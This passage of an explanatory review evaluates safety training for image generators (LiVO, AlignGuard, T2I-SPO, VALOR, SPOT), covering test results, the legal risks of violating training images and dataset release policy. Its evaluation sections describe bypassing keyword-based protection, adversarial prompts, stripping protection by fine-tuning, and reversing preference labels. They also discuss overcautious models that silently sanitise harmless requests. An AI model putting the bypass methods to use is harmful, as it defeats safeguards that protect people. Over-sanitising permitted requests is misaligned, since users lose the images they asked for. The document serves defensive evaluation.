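| LiVO | 12.34% | 1.54% | 1.03% | 45.65 | 24.11 |

LiVO did best on blood and horror, but Concept Ablation and the DPO baseline did better on nudity. Across all prompts, the judge flagged 4.4% of LiVO's images and 4.7% for each of the other two, so LiVO was hardly safer than a method without pairs. But LiVO handled all three kinds of content with one encoder, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a separate Concept Ablation model for each.

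Users often generate several images at once, which makes at least one violation more likely. With LiVO, 33% of five-image batches for nudity prompts contained at least one flagged image. If every image had the same 12.34% chance of failing, the figure would be 48%, so the failures must be concentrated in certain prompts.

Part of the drop in CLIP score is intended, because an image of a clothed woman is a poor match for a prompt that asks for a naked one. The bias prompts give a better measure of the unintended drop, since an image of a doctor can follow the equality principle and still show everything the prompt asks for. On those prompts, the CLIP score fell only from 21.24 to 20.08.

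Five human experts also rated a selection of images. They found toxic content in 1.25% of LiVO's images, 11.67% of Concept Ablation's and 40.83% of UCE's. The selection was harder than the full test because all of the original model's images in it were toxic. The experts also scored how well each image kept the rest of the prompt's meaning. LiVO and UCE both scored about 77 out of 100, compared with 84 for the original model and 21 for Concept Ablation.

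LiVO and Concept Ablation have almost equal CLIP scores, so the scores don't reflect a difference that was obvious to people. Wang and colleagues describe Concept Ablation's images as blurry and lacking detail. The published ratings don't include the DPO baseline, the strongest of the other methods trained on the same pairs as LiVO.

### The gender gap

Fair Diffusion, which detects the under-represented group and steers the image towards it during generation, was much better than LiVO at balancing men and women. It reduced the average gap between their shares from 56.27 points to 2.90, while LiVO reduced it to 33.69. LiVO did better on race, with a gap of 33.40 points to Fair Diffusion's 49.89. The experts preferred LiVO's balance overall and gave Fair Diffusion 30 out of 100 for keeping the meaning of the prompt.

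LiVO's result also depends on leaving the principle out for a random half of the images. Its labels always favour the rarer group, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would otherwise over-represent that group.

Suppose the original model draws 90% men for one occupation and 60% for another, and adding the principle reduces both to 10%. Taking half the images from the original model and half from the version with the principle gives 50% men for the first occupation but only 35% for the second. Wang and colleagues call this mixing "a crude trick". It works worse for race because half of the English teachers, for example, still come from the original model, which draws mostly White people.

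### How much of LiVO's data is necessary?

When Wang and colleagues used only 20% of the data, about 17,000 samples, LiVO still beat the DPO baseline and training on conforming images alone, and training time fell from 3.6 hours to less than one. They also report good results with 5% of the data, which they give as 8,500 samples, although 5% of the 86,030 samples is about 4,300.

This doesn't mean a fifth of the prompts would be enough. The toxicity half has 30 pairs per prompt, so a random fifth of the samples would still include at least one pair for nearly every prompt. A developer could probably make fewer images per prompt and spend the time saved on a wider range of prompts.

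### How new were LiVO's test prompts?

The toxicity test's prompts are variations on the training prompts, so the test mostly measures whether LiVO recognises requests like those it was trained on. It provides little evidence of how LiVO would handle a new kind of violation, such as a picture of torture without blood.

The nudity prompts are especially easy to recognise. All four examples published by Wang and colleagues begin with "Nudity body", including one for a hiker on a mountain. LiVO's search component chooses the principles for nudity, blood and horror by matching keywords, so it would easily detect these prompts. Adding the component to the test left the nudity result unchanged at 12.34%.

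A prompt without such a keyword, like the earlier one for an enraged woman in the style of Jenny Saville, could bypass LiVO's protection against nudity. If no keyword matches, the search component uses ChatGPT to check whether the prompt includes a person and, if so, adds one of the equality principles. The prompt for the enraged woman would then get a principle about gender or race, but none about nudity.

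Another weak point is the judge, LLaVA 1.5, which answered a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contained nudity. A judge answering a single question like this can miss a small wound or flag a harmless bare shoulder. The experts' ratings support the large reduction in toxic images, but the images they rated came from the same test prompts.

LiVO's bias score was only about 1.5% worse on careers and character words that were not in the training data than on those that were. Both sets of prompts ask for a photo of one person described by a career or a character word, so this shows only that LiVO can handle new words in a familiar sentence.

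### AlignGuard and 723 concepts

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on 723 harmful concepts, about seven times as many as earlier methods could remove. They tested it on new captions from CoProV2, on I2P and on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 932 human-written prompts. The table gives the share of flagged images before and after training, and the CLIP score for 3,000 harmless captions from COCO.

| Model | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score on COCO |
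|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 35.60 → 34.67 |

The cost on harmless captions was small for the two older models. On SDXL, the FID from real COCO photographs rose from 68.90 to 75.20, a larger loss. (Liu and colleagues' text gives 8% as the I2P result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that figure belongs to SDXL.)

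The best rival on the CoProV2 prompts was ESD-u, which erases concepts by fine-tuning the image model and left 22% of the images flagged. The comparison is uneven because AlignGuard learned from the full prompts and images, while the rival methods received only the names of the seven categories. Liu and colleagues had tried giving them all 723 concepts, but the methods broke down. These results support the claim that AlignGuard can handle a long list of concepts, but they don't show that training on pairs works better for a short list.

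Liu and colleagues also tested whether the conforming image has to be a realistic alternative. When they replaced it with a black image, the closest thing to a refusal, 21% of the images for unsafe prompts were still flagged, compared with 16% for an image with a warning sign over it and 7% for a matched safe image. The black image also worsened the FID on harmless captions from 70.96 to 85.38. These results are good evidence for using matched safe images, although the warning sign had a slightly better CLIP score.

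The effect of using more training data is unclear. The share of flagged images was 10% with a tenth of the data, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that more data helps, but the model did better with a tenth of the data than with half. Results may vary a lot by chance between training runs, so a gap of a few percentage points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

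### T2I-SPO against AlignGuard

Ruan and colleagues compared T2I-SPO with AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their results for AlignGuard on I2P are close to those of Liu and colleagues, which makes both sets of results more credible. Their table also includes Safe Latent Diffusion, which needs no training.

| Method | Flagged, I2P sexual prompts | Flagged, NSFW-56K sexual prompts | Flagged, all of I2P | PickScore, all of I2P | Combined score, all of I2P |
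|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31.90% | 57.05% | 35.49% | 19.56 | 0.696 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 11.92% | 36.35% | 18.83% | 19.45 | 0.762 |
| AlignGuard | 10.53% | 19.80% | 13.18% | 18.94 | 0.690 |
| T2I-SPO | 4.40% | 13.65% | 17.07% | 19.61 | 0.784 |

T2I-SPO did better than AlignGuard on sexual prompts but worse on I2P as a whole. It produced about 30% more flagged images on the full set, though Ruan and colleagues call its result "slightly higher".

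Even T2I-SPO's advantage on sexual content depends on which body parts count as nudity. On NSFW-56K, a detector counted 303 exposed body parts in T2I-SPO's images and 470 in AlignGuard's, including feet, bellies and armpits. But T2I-SPO's images had more exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks, with 68 to AlignGuard's 37. On the I2P sexual prompts, T2I-SPO's images had fewer of these, with 4 to AlignGuard's 30.

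### What the combined score rewards

Ruan and colleagues rank the methods mainly by their combined score, the Unified Alignment Score. If $Q$ is the average PickScore and $C$ the average safety cost, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(Q - 19.31) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-2.62 - C)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The constants are the averages for a model without safety training, so a model that matches them gets 0.5.

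On the full I2P set, the quality term is 0.57 for T2I-SPO and 0.41 for AlignGuard, while the safety terms are 0.99 and 0.97. Almost 90% of T2I-SPO's lead comes from quality. The safety term is so close to 1 that further improvements in safety can hardly raise the score. The original model scores higher than AlignGuard, although the detectors flagged 35% of its images and 13% of AlignGuard's.

Averaging the safety cost can also hide harmful images. Suppose one model produces 100 images with a safety cost of −5 each, and another produces 90 with a cost of −6.5 and 10 with a cost of 8.5. Both average −5, so they get the same safety term, even though the second model produced ten harmful images. A developer would learn more from the share of images above a fixed safety cost, reported next to the quality score.

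The score also favours T2I-SPO because PickScore and the safety-cost model were used both to choose the preferred images in its training data and to evaluate the trained model. The combined score would be more convincing if it used a quality model and a safety judge that played no part in the training.

### Unseen concepts and indirect prompts

AlignGuard's protection extends beyond its training captions, but how far is unclear. It reduced flagged images for concepts outside its list and for the human-written prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, but the reduction was much smaller in Lei and colleagues' test on Sage's harmful prompts. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap, but a fall from 51% to 7% on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a similar fall on another.

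The broad effect may come partly from overlap between the categories. Liu and colleagues found that the add-on trained only on hate reduced flagged images in all seven categories, from 51% to 14% on average. For sexual prompts, 11% of its images were flagged, compared with 16% for the add-on trained on sexual content. They attribute this to the overlap, since hateful scenes may also contain sexual insults.

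Every add-on may instead learn a general preference for pleasant pictures from CoProV2's very positive safe captions. A model with such an add-on would avoid kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, but it would also make a harmless funeral scene more cheerful. A test on sombre but acceptable prompts could distinguish the two explanations.

Models trained on these pairs have mixed results on adversarial prompts, which avoid obviously harmful words but still lead to harmful images. On four sets of these prompts, AlignGuard reduced the share of flagged images from 43–67% to 7–12%. T2I-SPO left 5.5% of images flagged on one set and 30.2% on another. A developer should therefore test several kinds of adversarial prompt. These should include prompts adapted to the trained model, because a determined user can keep trying until one works.

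### Harmless prompts

Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard and T2I-SPO on three collections of harmless prompts. AlignGuard lowered the CLIP score, which measures how closely an image matches its prompt, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and T2I-SPO lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6. AlignGuard slightly raised the aesthetic score in all three collections. A model that predicts human preferences rated T2I-SPO's images above the original model's in all three, and AlignGuard's below the original model's.

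These collections and COCO measure general damage, but their ordinary prompts rarely come close to a violation. A model could draw buses and kitchens perfectly and still put clothes on a classical nude or remove the wounds from a war photograph. Wang and colleagues raise similar cases, such as a soldier resisting an invasion, and leave open whether a model should draw them.

Over-refusal is easy to overlook in models like these because they always return an image rather than refusing. An overcautious model asked for a breastfeeding mother may draw her holding a bottle instead. A benchmark that only counts refusals would give it a perfect score. OVERT's harmless prompts would still be useful if a judge model checked whether each image contained the sensitive but acceptable detail from the prompt.

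### Later fine-tuning

People often fine-tune Stable Diffusion for a particular style or character, which may weaken the protection. The results above come from models tested right after alignment, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. Ordinary fine-tuning only reduces the denoising error on the new images, and nothing in its loss keeps the error on violating images high. Fine-tuning on watercolours may do little damage, but fine-tuning on nude paintings could easily reverse what the model learned about nudity.

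LiVO has a different weakness. Its value encoder learned to steer one particular noise-predicting network, and fine-tuning that network may change how it responds to the encoder. Users who run the model on their own computers can also leave the encoder out.

Liu and colleagues write that merging AlignGuard's add-on into the model's weights makes the alignment hard to reverse. Merging helps only if users can't get the original weights, which are public for all three models the team aligned. To check the claim on a new model, a developer could fine-tune the aligned version on a few thousand harmless images and repeat the safety test at intervals to see how quickly the share of flagged images rises.

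### Newer models

LiVO's results cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5, while AlignGuard and T2I-SPO also work on SDXL. AlignGuard's similar results on three models are encouraging, but all three are older and from the same family.

Adapting the methods to models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 may take more than new pictures. LiVO's value encoder is a copy of Stable Diffusion's small text encoder, and a model that processes prompts with a full language model would need a different one. Such a model might also interpret principles better, so fewer pairs could be enough. *InGuard*'s results show that recent open models still need some protection, but the tests of LiVO, AlignGuard and T2I-SPO can't show how well training on pairs would provide it.

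### Prompt rewriting with VALOR

VALOR, the method introduced in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, leaves the image model unchanged and needs no pairs. It works in four steps:

1. It checks the prompt for blocked words, for phrases similar in meaning to known unsafe ones, and for unsuitable acts in sensitive places, such as pole dancing in a congress.
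2. A grammar parser looks for prohibitions that an image model might ignore.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt if any of these checks finds a problem. Other prompts pass through unchanged.
4. A safety checker inspects the image. If it is still unsafe, the program asks for a new one in a safer style, such as an illustration.

VALOR raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7% on I2P's sexual prompts, and from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from the web forum 4chan. The CLIP score for harmless COCO captions stayed at 24.65. Rewriting added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

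The I2P result allows a rough comparison with methods that use pairs. VALOR left 7.3% of the images unsafe, while Ruan and colleagues report 10.5% for AlignGuard and 4.4% for T2I-SPO, from almost the same starting point. But ESD, the family of methods that includes ESD-u, left 9.3% unsafe in VALOR's test and 5.1% in Ruan and colleagues' test. ESD's results differ too much between the two setups to tell whether VALOR or T2I-SPO is safer.

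VALOR's clearest advantage is that it works immediately with a new generator. When a small Llama model did the rewriting, the share of safe images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 72.2% to 94.7%. But the quality of the language model matters. The smallest one tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed up to a third of the unsafe prompts in a test of ambiguous wording.

VALOR's tests also include harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones. One set of 412 prompts describes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in places such as mosques and memorials. In one configuration, VALOR wrongly flagged about 10 of the 153 harmless prompts (6.5%). When the language model rewrote every prompt without checking it first, the error rate was 100%, so the checks are essential.

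That error rate depends on what the developers consider harmless. Under VALOR's instructions, the language model must never use the word "zombie", so someone who asks for a portrait of a man as a zombie may get a different character. A model trained on a dataset with friendly cartoon zombies as conforming images could preserve more of the request. However, the program can show the user a rewritten prompt, so the user can see what changed.

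A company that runs its own image service can rewrite prompts to catch many harmful requests and use a model trained on pairs to handle the ones that rewriting misses. Rewriting offers little protection once the company releases the weights, because users can then send their prompts directly to the model.

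## What are the risks of making, storing and releasing violating images?

LiVO's toxicity half contains 27,120 violating images, one for every conforming image. A developer who builds such a dataset deliberately produces the material that the finished model should avoid. (The violating images in the bias half are ordinary portraits and pose few of the risks below.)

Testing can produce even more violating images. With up to 50 images per prompt, the original Stable Diffusion alone may have produced about 31,500 flagged images in the toxicity tests by Wang and colleagues. The six methods they compared on these prompts may have produced about 57,600 in total, more than twice the number in the training set. A program can score and delete test images immediately, but training images have to stay in storage.

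Pictures of zombies and bloody warriors are generally legal to make and keep. The legal risk is greatest for sexual images, especially those of children or real people.

### What may a developer not make at all?

Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, even if a computer generated them. A developer can't put them in a dataset as examples of what a model must never draw.

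In the United States, federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, or if someone has altered an image to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. A separate statute covers obscene drawings of children, even if the child doesn't exist. The main statute has a defence to possession for people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but this would not protect someone with thousands of training pairs.

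In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers realistic computer-made indecent images of children as well as photographs, and a later law covers drawings. These laws make it risky to test whether a model can produce such images, because the test may create one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let AI developers and child-protection organisations get authorisation for such tests. The proposal concerns testing, so it may not allow anyone to keep the results as training data.

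A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish the production and possession of child sexual abuse material, including realistic images. The EU has also amended its AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI practices that produce such material or intimate images of people without their consent. A developer has to comply with both laws, since the directive covers the images and the AI Act covers the systems.

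The gravest category of harm therefore can't have ordinary pairs, because no violating image would be lawful. Developers can't lawfully train a model to raise its denoising error on such images, and they can't measure success by counting violations outside an authorised test.

The legal risk depends on whether an image is itself illegal, not on whether it shows someone breaking the law. For example, one prompt in CoProV2's "illegal activity" category describes people selling weapons in an alley, but a picture of that crime is usually lawful to own.

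### Illegal images made by accident

A developer can make an illegal image without intending to. Some of the sexual captions in the supplement by Liu and colleagues don't make clear that the people they describe are adults. An image model could draw someone who looks younger than the caption's writer intended. Nobody inspects CoProV2's images one by one, so such an image could stay in the set unnoticed.

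The safest time to prevent sexual images of children is before generation. A developer can require every sexual caption to state that the people are adults, and reject captions that mention school, youth or an ambiguous age. The people in the resulting images may still look underage, so an automatic age check is also useful. If a suspected sexual image of a child turns up, the developer should stop the run, get legal advice about reporting the image, and avoid copying or sharing the file, since even sending it to a colleague for a second opinion could be an offence.

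Collecting images from elsewhere carries a similar risk. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that the outsourcing company Sama had delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images to OpenAI during a pilot project. According to a billing document, the batch included files labelled as child sexual abuse. OpenAI attributed this to a miscommunication and said it hadn't wanted such content or opened the files. Written instructions to contractors should therefore state what they must not collect as well as what they should.

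### Filtering and keeping concepts apart

For material that nobody may make, the main alternative is to keep the model from learning it. Child-protection organisations maintain lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and developers can check training images against these lists and remove the matches. Nobody has to look at the images again, but this method can't find images whose fingerprints aren't on the lists.

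Filtering at web scale is unreliable. Liu and colleagues write that collections such as LAION-5B, a set of billions of links to captioned images, contain unsafe or illegal content despite filtering. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had confirmed about 1,000 links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version the following year. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generated LiVO's images, was trained on part of the original collection.

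A model can combine concepts it learned separately, so removing illegal images from its training data isn't enough. A model trained on images of zombies and chefs can draw a zombie chef, and one trained on images of children and adult pornography may be able to combine those too. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the child-protection organisation Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data. A developer might remove all sexual images from a general-purpose model's training data, or all images of children from the data for a model that can draw adult nudity.

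This separation also matters for preference pairs. If a dataset pairs sexual images of adults with clothed ones, none of its images, including the conforming ones, should show children. Otherwise the dataset would combine the two kinds of content that the developer had earlier kept apart.

### Can a service avoid violating pairs altogether?

A company that runs its own image service can rewrite prompts, as VALOR does, without storing any violating images. SPOT, the method by Lee and colleagues, takes the same approach. A language model proposes several rewrites of a risky prompt, and the program picks the one with the lowest value of

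$$d + \alpha\max(0,\ u-\tau)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in meaning from the original prompt, $u$ is the language model's estimate of how unsafe the rewrite is, $\tau$ is the level of risk the company accepts, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 2, and a user asks for a warrior with a bloody axe. A rewrite with a "red-stained axe" has a distance of 0.2 and a risk of 0.5, so its value is 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. A rewrite with a "clean axe" has a distance of 0.4 and a risk of 0.1, so its value is 0.4. The program chooses the clean axe because its value is lower. The generator draws the picture, and a vision-language model checks it against the same limit. If the picture fails, the program starts again with new rewrites.

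On Stable Diffusion 1.5, detectors flagged 4% of SPOT's images for CoProV2, 6% for I2P and 4% for Unsafe Diffusion. They flagged 7% to 16% of images on the same sets for AlignGuard, which needs violating images for training. SPOT also barely changed how well images matched harmless COCO captions, with a CLIP score of 33.36 compared with 33.42 for the original model. These results weaken the case for making a large set of violating images, at least for a hosted service.

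But SPOT isn't suitable as the only protection against illegal images. SPOT has to generate an image before it can reject it, and if every attempt fails, it returns the last one anyway. A service should refuse prompts for sexual images of children before they reach the generator. Like VALOR, SPOT can't protect a model whose weights are public.

### Real people's likenesses

A sexual image of a real woman may look no more explicit than one of an invented adult, but it also harms someone who never agreed to it. She has no control over the image, even if it stays in a private training set.

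The law increasingly covers such images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult without consent. For a dataset developer, the US ban on publishing applies mainly when the images are released, but the ban on creating them in England and Wales can apply as soon as one is generated.

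Real people's names can enter a dataset through its prompts. LiVO's violating images came from unedited web prompts, which often name actors and other celebrities. A developer who uses crawled prompts should remove these names before generating images. Replacing a name with "a woman in her forties", for example, keeps most of the scene, and the principle "nudity is inappropriate" doesn't depend on who is shown.

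Some projects, such as the Angelina Jolie tests described earlier, need images of a real person because they aim to stop the model from generating that person's likeness. Ordinary, clothed portraits are enough to test whether a detector still recognises the person, so there is no reason to make a sexual or humiliating image. The developer should still ask for consent where possible and delete the images after the test.

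Consent has to cover the actual use. A person who agrees to pose nude for a photographer hasn't necessarily agreed to appear in a training set, especially not as the "violating" half of a pair. The contract should state the purpose, identify who will receive the images, and make clear that withdrawing consent can remove a photograph from the dataset but not from existing copies of the dataset or models already trained on it.

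Storing personal information is also a risk for datasets like Sage. Lei and colleagues invented their 1,000 users, so the religions and mental illnesses in the profiles don't describe real people. Using real users instead would make the labels more realistic, but the developer would have to store sensitive information about identifiable people, including which violent or sexual images they are willing to see. A list of permitted concepts without the personal attributes would be safer to store.

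### What does reviewing do to people?

Someone has to look at violating images for the labels to be trustworthy. In their ethics section, Wang and colleagues discuss the limits of LiVO's performance and principles, but not the welfare of the five experts who judged its images.

Most evidence on the effects of viewing violating images comes from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content more frequently also had more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues and those who heard that their work mattered.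 A single survey can't prove that the content caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

Dataset reviewers mostly see generated pictures, unlike moderators, who often see real abuse and deaths. Knowing that a wound isn't real may make it easier to look at, but realistic images can still be upsetting, and a reviewer may see hundreds in a row. Nobody should assume synthetic images are harmless to review without asking the reviewers.

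The most reliable way to protect reviewers is to show them fewer violating images. If two reviewers check a random sample of 400 of LiVO's toxicity pairs, each sees about 1.5% of the violating images. Judge models can sort the rest, so that people look only at the cases where the models disagree.

Changing how the images appear also helps. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found that showing images in grey reduced the emotional impact on working reviewers, while full blurring made the work difficult. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested blurred images that reviewers could partly uncover as needed. This reduced the emotional impact without making their decisions slower or less accurate.

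These tools suit some principles better than others. A reviewer checking "bloody scenes are inappropriate" may need to switch the colour back on, because blood and mud can look alike in grey. Colour rarely matters for nudity, so a small grey image is often enough.

Other common measures have less direct evidence behind them, but they are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Reviewers should see a description of the work before they agree to it, be able to skip a category without losing pay, and take regular breaks. Counselling should be confidential, so that reviewers can get help for something like nightmares without telling a manager. People who write and clean explicit prompts, such as whoever deleted the toxic words from LiVO's 904 prompts by hand, need the same protection.

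### A preference label can be reversed

Someone who obtains a preference dataset could reverse its labels and use it to train a model to produce violations. Closely matched pairs increase this risk because they would help the model learn, for example, to add blood to an image of a warrior without changing the warrior.

Removing the labels before release would achieve little, because anyone can see which warrior is bloody.

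The risk such a set would add depends on the model. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 already produces nudity in response to most requests for it, so a reversed LiVO would give a malicious user little new. The added risk is greater for models whose developers removed a capability, and for kinds of violations that are rare on the web.

Sage's reversed pairs for tolerant users didn't make the trained models more harmful overall. But Sage also contains many labels that favour the safe image, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone reversed every label.

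### Prompts, gated access or full release?

A developer can share the dataset without giving everyone the violating images. The three main policies have different costs:

| Policy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without images | The wording, the range of concepts and the results of similar images they generate themselves | They can't inspect the actual pairs, and some prompts are explicit |
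| Gated access, for approved researchers | The actual images and labels | Approved users can leak copies, and the gatekeeper can turn critics away |
| Full public release | Everything, including whether training on the same pairs gives the same results | Anyone can misuse the set, and nobody can recall the copies |

Developers commonly release prompts without images, as in I2P, Unsafe Diffusion and the original CoPro. If the developer also publishes the random seeds and the exact version of a public generator, others can recreate nearly the same images. Withholding the images therefore gives only limited protection, but it avoids distributing thousands of violating images to people who may never have read the warning.

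The makers of the three main datasets made different choices:

- **LiVO:** Wang and colleagues link to public code. They present the dataset as a step towards future research but don't announce a release of the images. They mask the most sensitive pictures in the paper.
- **CoProV2:** Liu and colleagues write that they will release the dataset as open source, along with code and models. They also print the complete instructions for writing harmful captions.
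- **Sage:** Lei and colleagues state that their code, data and models are public. A judge model flagged 91% of the images for Sage's unsafe prompts, so a full release contains a large number of violations.

The best argument for openness is that published descriptions leave important questions unanswered. Wang and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the labelling, and readers would need the images to find out how many of LiVO's supposedly violating pictures are harmless. Outsiders could also find an illegal image, or a real person's face, that the makers had missed.

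CoProV2 shows both the value and the limits of sharing. Sharing let Lei and colleagues measure its captions with a different judge, and they found a much higher share of violations than Liu and colleagues had. SPOT's tests also used the captions. However, the shares of flagged images that Lee and colleagues report for AlignGuard match those in the original paper to two decimal places on all three test sets and all three models. They probably copied these figures instead of repeating the tests, so the match doesn't necessarily confirm the original results.

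Neither of these uses required the original violating images, because captions were enough to measure another generator or compare a new method. Checking labels, finding shortcuts such as lighting, and repeating the training exactly do require the images, but far fewer people do those tasks. Releasing only the conforming images wouldn't be enough, because training on them alone left most of LiVO's nudity problem in place.

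Gated access is the better default for sexual images and realistic gore, but the code, principles, audit results and non-explicit prompts should be open to everyone. An independent group should be able to choose its own random sample of the images, since a sample picked by the dataset's makers could hide errors. Full release seems reasonable for mild horror, such as a cartoon zombie, because these images add almost nothing to what anyone can already find.

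Gating also helps if an image turns out to show a real person or a child, because the developer knows who has a copy and can tell them to delete it. After a full release, the developer can only remove the file from the download page.
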